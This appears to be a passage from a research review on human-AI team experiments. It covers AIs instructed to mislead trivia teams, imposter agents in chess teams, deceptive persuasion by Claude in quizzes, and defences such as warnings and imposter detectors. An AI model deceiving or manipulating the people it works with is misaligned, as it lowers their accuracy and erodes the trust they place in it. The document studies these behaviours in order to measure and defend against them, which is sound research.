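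Participants in the first experiment could tell how often the AI had been wrong but not why. On a seven-point scale, they rated honest mistakes 5.7 as an explanation for the always-wrong AI's answers, and instructions to mislead them, the true explanation, 5.9. The distinction matters because a team that mistakes an adversary for a weak player will expect its errors to be random.

### An AI that chose when to lie

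The trivia experiment in *Learning to Lie* tested this harder kind of adversary on whole teams. For the first 10 of the 25 rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time and did not try to mislead anyone. For the last 15, it chose each round whether to answer correctly, aiming to lower the team's score without losing too much influence. The students knew they had to form an opinion of the AI, but not that it would later try to lower their score.

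To make these decisions, the AI used a model that predicted how the team would divide its influence points. Twelve teams faced a version built on a psychological theory of trust, in which people trust a teammate according to how many right and wrong answers they have seen the teammate give. The other 13 faced a version built on a small neural network trained on the choices of earlier players. The neural network predicted the teams' choices better than the theory did. The theory's predictions of the influence matrix were less accurate than assuming that everyone gets equal points.

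The researchers compared each group's average points score, the total that members placed on teammates who turned out to be right, before and during the attack. The neural-network version of the attack lowered this score significantly (p < 0.01), but the version based on trust theory did not (p = 0.12). A direct comparison of the two attacks found a difference (p < 0.05). The first two results alone wouldn't show that one attack was worse than the other, because a real effect can easily miss significance with 12 teams.

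Over the 15 rounds, teams placed fewer and fewer points on the AI's answers. The decline was clear with the neural-network version (p < 0.001) and weak with the trust-theory version. *Learning to Lie* concludes that people do learn to distrust a bad AI, but only after it has done much of its damage. The teams did not learn to favour their best human member or to discount their worst. The points placed on those members' answers showed only weak trends, which ran slightly in the wrong direction in teams that faced the trust-theory version. This may be because the students' abilities were too similar to tell apart, or because 25 rounds are too few. The all-human teams that divided chips over 45 questions did favour their more accurate members, but only by a few chips.

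The decline in points may reflect more than distrust, because the researchers counted all the points on the AI's answer, including those given to people who chose the same answer. If the AI's answers start to match fewer students' answers, they will get fewer points even if everyone trusts the AI as much as before. Counting only the points given to the AI in rounds where nobody else chose its answer would avoid this problem.

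Teams gave the AI more points on harder questions, where they had the least knowledge to check its answers. In a sample conversation from the fourth round, the players were choosing between Berkshire and Hertfordshire. One guessed Hertfordshire and said this was only because the AI had said so. The AI had been right in all three earlier rounds.

### Language models in the players' place

*Learning to Lie* also tested whether language models would divide the points better than the players had. The researchers replayed the recorded games and asked each model to divide 100 points in a player's place. The models saw who had been right in earlier rounds, the current answers and the players' chat. They did not see the question, because they might already have known the answer. The adversary chose its actions based on who was right and wrong, not on how anyone divided their points, so it would have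 behaved the same way if the models had been playing.

Over all 25 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than the human teams, and o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini scored slightly lower. All four scored significantly worse during the attack (p < 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini and p < 0.01 for the others), even though they had been warned that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose and told to identify any such teammate. The people had no such warning, so the comparison, if anything, favours the models.

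GPT-4o-mini scored clearly higher when it could read the chat, so the chat must have contained clues about who was right that were missing from the players' records. Giving the model the full history instead of the last three rounds made little difference.

The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, lost the most points. *Learning to Lie* suggests that step-by-step reasoning may magnify an early mistake, but also notes that these models had the highest scores before the attack and so had more points to lose. Part of the loss was unavoidable, because no player can earn points on a question that every member gets wrong. The students were right about 43% of the time. If their errors were independent, at least one of the four members would be right on about 95% of questions with the honest AI, but on only 81% with an AI that was always wrong.

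### Misdirection or just more mistakes?

Every team in *Learning to Lie* played the honest rounds before the adversarial rounds, which makes it hard to say what caused the drop in scores. Players may have grown tired or bored over the session, for example, or started choosing harder questions.

The published figures show that the questions didn't get much harder during the attack and the players didn't get worse at answering them. Players chose hard questions 47% of the time before the attack and 49% during it, and their own accuracy across all difficulty levels rose slightly, from about 42% to 45%. These figures cover 375 rounds, which is 15 teams' worth, not 25. Players could still have become less careful about dividing their points.

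A bigger gap is that no team played with an AI that was equally inaccurate but not trying to mislead. A less accurate AI will lower the points score even if its mistakes are random. For example, if each of the three people keeps giving the AI 40 points and its accuracy drops from 75% to 45%, the team loses an average of 36 out of 300 points per round.

The example team shows how different the two effects can be. Suppose the AI's mistakes all fall on the 43.2% of questions that exactly two of the three people get right, and it is right on the other 56.8%. The table compares this AI with one that is right equally often but makes its mistakes at random. The team uses log-odds weights in every row that includes an AI.

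| AI member | AI's accuracy | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75.0% | 0.756 |
| Mistakes at random | 56.8% | 0.625 |
| Mistakes where two people are right | 56.8% | 0.504 |
| None | | 0.648 |

A before-and-after comparison would show a loss of 0.252. About half of that (0.131) comes from the AI's lower accuracy. The rest (0.121) comes from which questions it gets wrong, and only this part is misdirection. To separate the two in an experiment, researchers would need to randomly assign teams to the attack or to one of three control conditions.

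| Control condition | AI in the last 15 rounds | What a comparison with the attacked teams would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | Still 75% accurate | The whole effect of the attack, free of changes over time |
| Equally inaccurate | Wrong as often as the adversary, but at random | The effect of choosing when to be wrong |
| No AI | Absent | Whether the attacked teams would have done better alone |

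The second control is the most important. It is also the hardest to run, because the adversary's accuracy isn't known in advance. One solution is to pair each control team with an attacked team that has already played, and have the control team's AI give as many wrong answers at each level of difficulty as the adversary did. Those wrong answers would also have to be as plausible as the adversary's.

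A chess experiment by Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, comes closer to this design. Teams of four AI agents discussed and voted on each move against a chess program. In some teams, one agent was an imposter that argued for bad moves. In others, a weaker but honest model took its place. The chess program also scored the final positions in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), with positive scores favouring the team.

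| Team | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest agents | +198 | +271 |
| One weak but honest agent | +91 | +87 |
| One imposter | −116 | −90 |

Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from deception, not incompetence, because the imposter set the team back by a median of 314 centipawns and the weak agent by only 107. The gap between the means is smaller, at 361 and 184. The weak agent also wasn't matched to the imposter. It presumably recommended good moves some of the time, while the imposter kept pushing bad ones, so part of the gap may come from the amount of bad advice rather than the deceit behind it. Each condition had only 20 games.

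In a hidden-profile task, where each member holds different facts, an adversary can do harm just by withholding its own. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) studied groups of language models that had to reconstruct a story from scattered testimony. A majority of the honest members voted for the true version in 72.5% of runs without a deceiver and 14.2% of runs with one. To separate the effect of false information from that of missing information, the study also ran groups in which a key member left the discussion after giving honest testimony, false testimony or none. Experiments on human-AI teams could use the same three conditions.

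### When the AI argues for the wrong answer

The AI in *Learning to Lie* showed the players its answer but didn't argue for it. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well an AI can persuade people in conversation. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-option questions for a reward. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, which was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for persuading them. The persuader argued for either the correct or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that its input might not be helpful.

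| Persuader | Quiz takers' accuracy, persuader truthful | Quiz takers' accuracy, persuader deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

The experiment includes people who worked alone, so it gives all three accuracies that the measures require. The honest bonus for Claude is 12.2 points, the adversarial penalty is 15.1 and the replacement cost is 27.3. The break-even point is 45%, assuming that an honest AI always argues for the right answer. If an honest AI were right 75% of the time and its mistakes were as persuasive as Claude's lies, the bonus would shrink to 5.4 points and the break-even point to 26%. This is fairly close to the example team's 20%, although the 26% comes from conversations and the 20% from counting votes.

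In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, accuracy was 75.3% for people working alone, 83.6% with truthful persuasion and 57.8% with deceptive persuasion. Deceptive persuasion again lowered accuracy more than truthful persuasion raised it, partly because people who are already right 70% or 75% of the time have more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

In the main experiment, people agreed with the truthful Claude 88.6% of the time and answered correctly 82.4% of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile, because on a two-option question agreeing with a truthful persuader should mean answering correctly. The mix of questions may partly explain this, since some were forecasts of future events, which are not intellective tasks. The rate of agreement with deceptive persuasion (45.7% for Claude) overstates Claude's influence, because people working alone chose the wrong answer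 about 30% of the time.

Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, losing about one percentage point of agreement per question, while the human persuaders did not. Agreement fell by about 1.6 points per question when Claude argued for the wrong answer, but did not clearly fall when it argued for the right one. People who had confidently resisted one of Claude's lies were less likely to agree with it afterwards, so spotting a lie can partly replace feedback for people who know the subject well enough to spot one. Even at 1.6 points per question, Claude's deceptive arguments would have lost only about 14 points of agreement over the whole quiz.

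Claude's persuasiveness seems to come partly from its tone. It used more words of total certainty, such as "completely", than the human persuaders did, and in a statistical analysis this accounted for a small part of its advantage. Jones and colleagues also found an AI more persuasive than people arguing for assigned answers, by a larger margin (83% against 65% across all conversations). The AI already had an advantage in the first conversation, before it had any record to rely on.

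These experiments tested people one at a time, but the results suggest that taking away an AI's vote would not protect a team. If an AI without a vote lowered each person's accuracy from 60% to 45%, about the drop Claude caused, the accuracy of the three people's majority vote would fall from 64.8% to 42.5%. That is slightly worse than if an always-wrong AI had an equal vote but could not speak. The true figure could be higher or lower, because an AI that spoke to the whole team would probably push everyone towards the same mistakes, and teammates might help one another resist.

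Some studies measure an attack's success by asking people how much they trust the AI. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), an AI justified either correct or wrong answers using the same explanation template, and people's trust was not substantially lower when the answers were wrong. This shows that people had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. But a trust rating doesn't show whether anyone would have given up a correct answer, so it can't replace a measure of accuracy.

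### Tested defences

Feedback is the best-supported defence for people, but it has limits. The teams in *Learning to Lie* learned the correct answer after every round, and the adversary still lowered their scores. Outside a quiz, people often learn the correct answer late or not at all.

Warning the members is easier, but it can lower a team's score. Le Mercier and colleagues told some of their chess teams that one member might be an imposter. When there was no imposter, the warning lowered the mean score from +271 to +159. Honest agents accused one another, and some concluded that they must be the imposter. When there was an imposter, the mean was −90 without the warning and +162 with it. By these figures, a warning raises the expected score only if the chance of an imposter is above about 31%. The estimate is rough because warned and unwarned teams did not face quite the same imposters.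 People may also react to a warning differently from AI agents.

Le Mercier and colleagues got better results with a separate detector, a small language model trained to read the discussion and estimate how likely each agent was to be an imposter. Against a stronger set of imposters, teams without a defence had a median score of −284.5. The median rose to +30.5 when the agents were shown the detector's estimates, and to +262 when the detector could expel suspects without explanation, slightly above the score of teams with no imposter. When it could expel agents, the detector removed the imposter in 89% of games and an honest agent only once.

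Expulsion had an advantage in this test because the imposter stayed the same throughout each game, so the detector had to catch it only once. In the other conditions, a different agent could be the imposter on each turn. No condition tested how often expulsion removes an honest member from a team without an imposter. The equivalent for a human-AI team would be a program that mutes an AI it suspects, and its value would depend on how often it muted an honest one.

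Adding a second, different AI may also help. Nilayam and colleagues ran debates among three copies of Llama, one of which was adversarial. At least one honest member ended up wrong on 30.8% of the questions that all the honest members had first answered correctly. When gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the honest copies, the figure fell to 6.1%, below the 13.6% for three honest copies. The same swap also helped in two settings with GPT-4.1, though less.

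Nilayam and colleagues credit the mix of models for the improvement, but gpt-oss-120b may also be better at mathematics than Llama-3.1-70B. It counted as one of the two honest members, so some of the improvement may come from its own ability to keep a correct answer. To find out whether variety itself protects a team, researchers could swap in a different model that is no more accurate than the one it replaces, and score only the honest member that was not replaced.

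## Do these tests still work when the AI alone is nearly always right?

Most of the AIs in the experiments described so far were wrong on at least one question in ten. If an AI is right 98% of the time, a team can beat it by at most two percentage points, and the team's accuracy mostly shows how often people follow the AI. This is a ceiling effect, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate good performance from very good performance.

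Suppose a person is right on 60% of two-option questions, an AI is right on 98%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 40.4% of questions. The AI alone is right on 39.2%, and the person alone on 1.2%. If the person follows the AI in a share d of their disagreements, regardless of who is right, the pair's accuracy is

0.60 + 0.38d.

A pair that scores 79% has followed the AI in half of their disagreements, and one that scores 98% has followed it in all of them. To beat the AI, the person must choose correctly in more than 97% of disagreements, and even perfect choices would beat it by only 1.2 points. Adding two more people barely helps, because the earlier log-odds calculation shows that this AI outweighs three such people even when they all agree.

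The AI's mistakes also become too rare to study. The person is right and the AI wrong only about once in 83 questions, so a player in a 25-round game would probably never get a chance to over-rely on it. Detecting an improvement in team accuracy from 98% to 99% would take about 2,300 independent answers in each condition. The 625 rounds of *Learning to Lie* may provide only as much information as about 184 independent answers.

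Errors in the answer key matter little when an AI is often wrong, but they become a serious problem when it is nearly always right. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, revised ambiguous and erroneous questions in its factual test in October. If 2% of a quiz's official answers are wrong and the AI is right on 98% of questions, about half of the AI's apparent mistakes are actually mistakes in the key. On those questions, teams that followed the AI would lose points, and people who stuck with the key's wrong answer would seem to have caught an AI error.

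Even when the AI alone is nearly always right, the team may not be. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, people using the models did far worse than the models did alone. A test with a nearly perfect AI can still measure how much of the AI's knowledge reaches the user, but it is much worse at measuring whether people can tell when the AI is wrong.

### What leading models still get wrong

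Models have improved quickly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects. The best score reported in Phan, Gatti and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) was 8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a page about its strongest generally available model, reports a score of 74.2% for that model with access to tools, compared with 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Leading models tend to do better on reasoning than on obscure facts. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but only 58% and 50% on the knowledge questions. On some reasoning tests, the best models already get nearly every question right. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored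 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which experts with PhDs score 65%, because it no longer separated the best models.

Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of questions correctly on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it was wrong on about 12% of questions and gave a partial answer or none on the other 9%.

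Models differ greatly in what they do when they don't know a fact. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. The lowest rate among leading models was 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, down from 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

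Whether an AI guesses or declines to answer matters for teams as much as its accuracy does. Suppose an AI answers 79% of the questions correctly and declines to answer the rest, and a person can correctly answer a fifth of those. The pair can score 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.2, or 83.2%, without the person ever having to overrule the AI. If the AI guesses instead, the person has to notice which answers are guesses. A researcher studying over-reliance needs an AI that guesses, while one studying how people and AIs divide up work might prefer an AI that declines.

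Choosing harder questions doesn't necessarily solve the ceiling problem. Few people could answer the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, or even recognise a correct answer. Useful questions for a human-AI team are ones where the AI sometimes makes mistakes and people can help correct them.

### Fixing the AI's accuracy

The simplest solution is to decide in advance which questions the AI will get wrong. *Learning to Lie* did this in its first ten rounds, when the AI was right 75% of the time. Experimenters can then include as many AI errors as they need and randomly assign teams to a more or less accurate AI.

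The main drawback is that results for a 75% accurate AI may not apply to a more accurate one. Suppose a team correctly answers 95% of the questions the AI gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. The table shows what happens if the AI improves and the team doesn't change its behaviour.

| AI's accuracy | Team's accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 81.3% | +6.3 points |
| 85% | 86.8% | +1.8 points |
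| 95% | 92.3% | −2.8 points |
| 98% | 93.9% | −4.1 points |

The team beats the AI only if the AI's accuracy is below about 89%. An experiment with a 75% accurate AI would find synergy, even though the team would do worse than the AI alone if the AI were 98% accurate. In practice, people would probably trust the better AI more, so they would reject fewer of its correct answers and catch fewer of its mistakes. Experimenters can measure how much people's behaviour changes only by testing several levels of AI accuracy.

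Invented mistakes may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. A more realistic method keeps the AI's own answers but raises the share of questions it got wrong. If an AI misses 60 questions out of 3,000, a researcher can mix 20 of those with 60 that it answered correctly. The AI will then be right 75% of the time, and its mistakes and arguments will be genuine. However, the mistakes will still be far more frequent than outside the experiment, which may make participants unusually suspicious.

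### Writing questions that divide people and AI

The quiz tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel* used questions that trivia experts had written to be hard for people and AI in different ways. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, had earlier studied which kinds of question do this. They analysed more than 300,000 answers from 155 trivia players and about 70 AI systems with a model called CAIMIRA. It builds on item response theory, a method from exam design in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a person's skill and the question's difficulty. CAIMIRA does this for several skills at once:

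P(correct) = σ((s − d) · r)

Here, s lists the answerer's skills, d lists the question's difficulty on each skill, and r gives each skill's relevance to the question, with the relevances adding up to one. For each skill, the model multiplies the gap between skill and difficulty by the skill's relevance. It then adds the results and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The model estimates d and r from the question's wording, so it can make predictions about questions nobody has answered yet.

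For example, suppose a question draws on two skills, interpreting indirect clues and recalling facts. A person's skill exceeds the question's difficulty by 1 on clues and falls short by 1 on facts. An AI's skill falls short by 0.5 on clues and exceeds the difficulty by 2 on facts. If clues have a relevance of 0.8 and facts 0.2, the person has a 65% chance of being right and the AI has 50%. If the relevances are reversed, the person's chance falls to 35% and the AI's rises to 82%.

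Gor and colleagues found that people did better on questions with indirect references that required an intuitive leap, while models such as GPT-4 Turbo did better at retrieving specific facts about events and places. The comparison probably overstates people's ability somewhat. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so the researchers combined players of similar ability into artificial players, some made up of 15 people. When several people in a group had answered the same question, the researchers used the majority's answer. The models are also old, and newer ones may have closed the gap.

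The tournament's question writers used themes such as wordplay, cultural references and reasoning about time, and the 16 AI systems were between 30% and 80% accurate. This gave people AI mistakes to catch, but it also means that some of the synergy the tournament found came from the choice of questions. Questions that weren't chosen to produce AI mistakes would probably give people fewer chances to help. The themes may also have shown players when to be suspicious, since teams muted their AIs up to 30% more on difficult topics such as music and spatial reasoning. *AI, Take the Wheel* acknowledges that AI failures in the workplace may be less predictable.

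Such questions also go out of date. For its physics test CritPt, Artificial Analysis started with 70 research-level questions and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra still solved 72% of the remaining 40. Researchers who write quiz questions to be hard for one model will need to retest them on the model their participants use.

### Unpublished and reworded questions

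A model may have seen a published question and its answer during training, which is known as contamination. Test makers increasingly prevent this by keeping questions unpublished. Scale Labs, one of the organisations behind Humanity's Last Exam, keeps a private set of questions to check whether models do better on the public ones. Artificial Analysis raised the share of its main index that uses private questions or answers from 40% in September 2026 to 60% in October.

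The available comparison doesn't show how much contamination matters. In October, the net scores of 86 models differed by an average of only 0.2 points between the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience. But Artificial Analysis had adjusted the public set to match the private one and had only just released it, so we would expect similar scores whether or not models memorise published questions.

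Questions are also hard to keep secret in an experiment with a commercial AI, because the AI's provider receives them all. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, though some customers can avoid this. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified reasoning tests on an earlier Fable model because it would have had to expose its private questions. Secrecy also makes it harder for other researchers to check or repeat an experiment.

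Even if the test questions are kept perfectly secret, a capable AI can still answer them correctly by reasoning or by using facts it learned in training. Secrecy only prevents it from recalling memorized answers. Sheffer and colleagues used medical questions that clinicians had written or checked in-house, and GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered about three-quarters of the ones students discussed. A 2026 model might well do much better on the same questions.

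Rewording a familiar puzzle may also leave the AI ahead of people. Before the main study, Shao found that current models still outperform people on the Wason card task when the cards show unfamiliar labels. In the replays with neutral words, reasoning-mode groups mostly agreed on wrong answers, but those agents had started from human participants' mostly wrong answers, so their failure doesn't show that an AI solving the reworded puzzle from scratch would get it wrong. Rewording can also make a puzzle harder for people, so an experimenter needs to test both versions on people before comparing them.

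### Giving people facts the AI lacks

Hidden-profile experiments won't become obsolete as AI improves, because an AI can't be sure of the answer, however well it reasons, if only the people have the critical facts. This setup resembles many jobs. A doctor can examine a patient and a manager may know why a project failed, while the AI has only the information they give it.

However, the researcher has to choose a suitable baseline. Suppose an AI picks the best of three job candidates one time in three without the people's facts, and 98% of the time with all of them. A team that is right 60% of the time beats the uninformed AI by 27 points but falls 38 points short of the informed one. Reporting only the first figure would count any gain from simply giving the AI those facts as synergy. The second figure shows how much accuracy the team lost by leaving facts out, misunderstanding the AI or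 rejecting its advice.

A hidden profile mainly tests whether people share what they know. To test whether they can also recognise a wrong answer, the experimenter needs some cases where the AI is wrong even after receiving all the facts. Setting the AI's accuracy in advance would combine the two methods.

### Can AI agents replace the participants?

Simulated participants would be much cheaper than human ones, and researchers could run thousands of teams with them. Shao used the Wason replays, where each agent started with one participant's private answer, to test how closely such agents resemble real people.

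The agents agreed far more often than the people had. Of the 45 human groups in which every person posted a message, 51.1% ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the chat-mode replays and 95.6% of the reasoning-mode replays. Letting the discussions run to their full length instead of stopping when everyone agreed made little difference. Only 0.2% of the agents stayed silent throughout, compared with 20.1% of the people.

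To find out whether the agents were persuading one another, Shao hid their messages from each other on the original puzzle.

| Agents | Messages | All agreed, correct | All agreed, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat mode | Hidden | 26.3% | 4.7% |
| Chat mode | Visible | 55.0% | 32.0% |
| Reasoning mode | Hidden | 91.0% | 0% |
| Reasoning mode | Visible | 88.3% | 11.7% |

In chat mode, agents reached agreement mostly by exchanging messages, and they agreed on both correct and wrong answers. The reasoning-mode agents generally solved the puzzle on their own, without needing a discussion. They were supposed to reason from a participant's beliefs, but mostly used their own ability instead, and only 17.1% of them kept their assigned answer throughout the main replay.

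On the reworded puzzle, 74% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer. Shao did not hide the messages on this puzzle, so it isn't clear whether the agents persuaded one another or made the same mistake separately. Either way, someone who used the agents to predict human behaviour would have expected far more agreement than people show.

Better instructions helped only a little. Telling chat-mode agents to stay faithful to their role reduced full agreement from 98.7% to 81.7%. Adding a reminder of their starting belief on every turn didn't reduce it further. Researchers also can't correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount from the agents' agreement. When Shao used the method on a classroom discussion about the ethics of AI in hiring, the agents held on to their opinions more than the students had. That comparison involved only 20 people, but it suggests that the error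 can change direction when a question has no correct answer.

There is still some case for simulated participants. During discussion, the chat-mode groups became less accurate about as often as the human groups did, and in *Learning to Lie* some language models divided influence points about as successfully as people. Researchers can reasonably use agents to find confusing instructions or test scoring software before recruiting people. But experiments on human-AI teams are meant to measure when people give way, and Shao's agents got this most wrong. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients also did better than real people. Both studies used particular models and prompts, so other agents might imitate people more closely, but researchers would need to check them against human groups first.

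### Do the results apply to real work?

Some of the problems found in quizzes also appear in professional tasks. Quiz players had trouble when an AI supported their wrong answer, and in the clinical data that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, radiologists who overruled an AI were right less than half the time. The same calculations also apply to professional tasks, because nothing in them is specific to trivia.

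The measured rates are less likely to carry over to other settings. *AI, Take the Wheel* warns that a competitive quiz may not resemble medical diagnosis or legal review, where people face different pressures. The players in its study were enthusiasts who knew the game well, and sessions lasted about two hours. Over months, people might become complacent about an AI that is usually right, or learn where it fails.

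Fast feedback is probably the biggest difference. The quiz players got better at choosing between two AIs, but they learned the correct answers as they played. When Jones and colleagues randomly assigned feedback, only the people who received it learned to discount an AI that was always wrong. Late feedback may be better than none, but it arrives after people have acted on the AI's advice.

A very accurate AI makes learning even slower. Suppose an office handles 20 cases a day with an AI that is right 98% of the time, and later learns the correct outcome of one case in ten. It would discover an AI mistake about once every 25 working days. Some outcomes never become known, such as whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. Researchers could study delayed feedback by randomly assigning teams to see the answers after every question, after every ten, or only at the end.

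Questions with disputed answers are harder to study because nobody can say whether following the AI was a mistake. Researchers often use a panel of experts to set the answer, but this only measures agreement with the panel, and an AI that disagrees with the experts could be right. People may also argue differently when they care about the conclusion, as Massolo and Traversi's groups seemed to do when judging arguments about abortion.

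Many jobs combine checkable questions with disputed ones. A lawyer reviewing an AI's draft can look up whether a cited case exists, but good lawyers may disagree about whether it is the best case to cite. Quiz experiments are a better guide to how often lawyers will catch an invented case than to how they will respond to a debatable argument.
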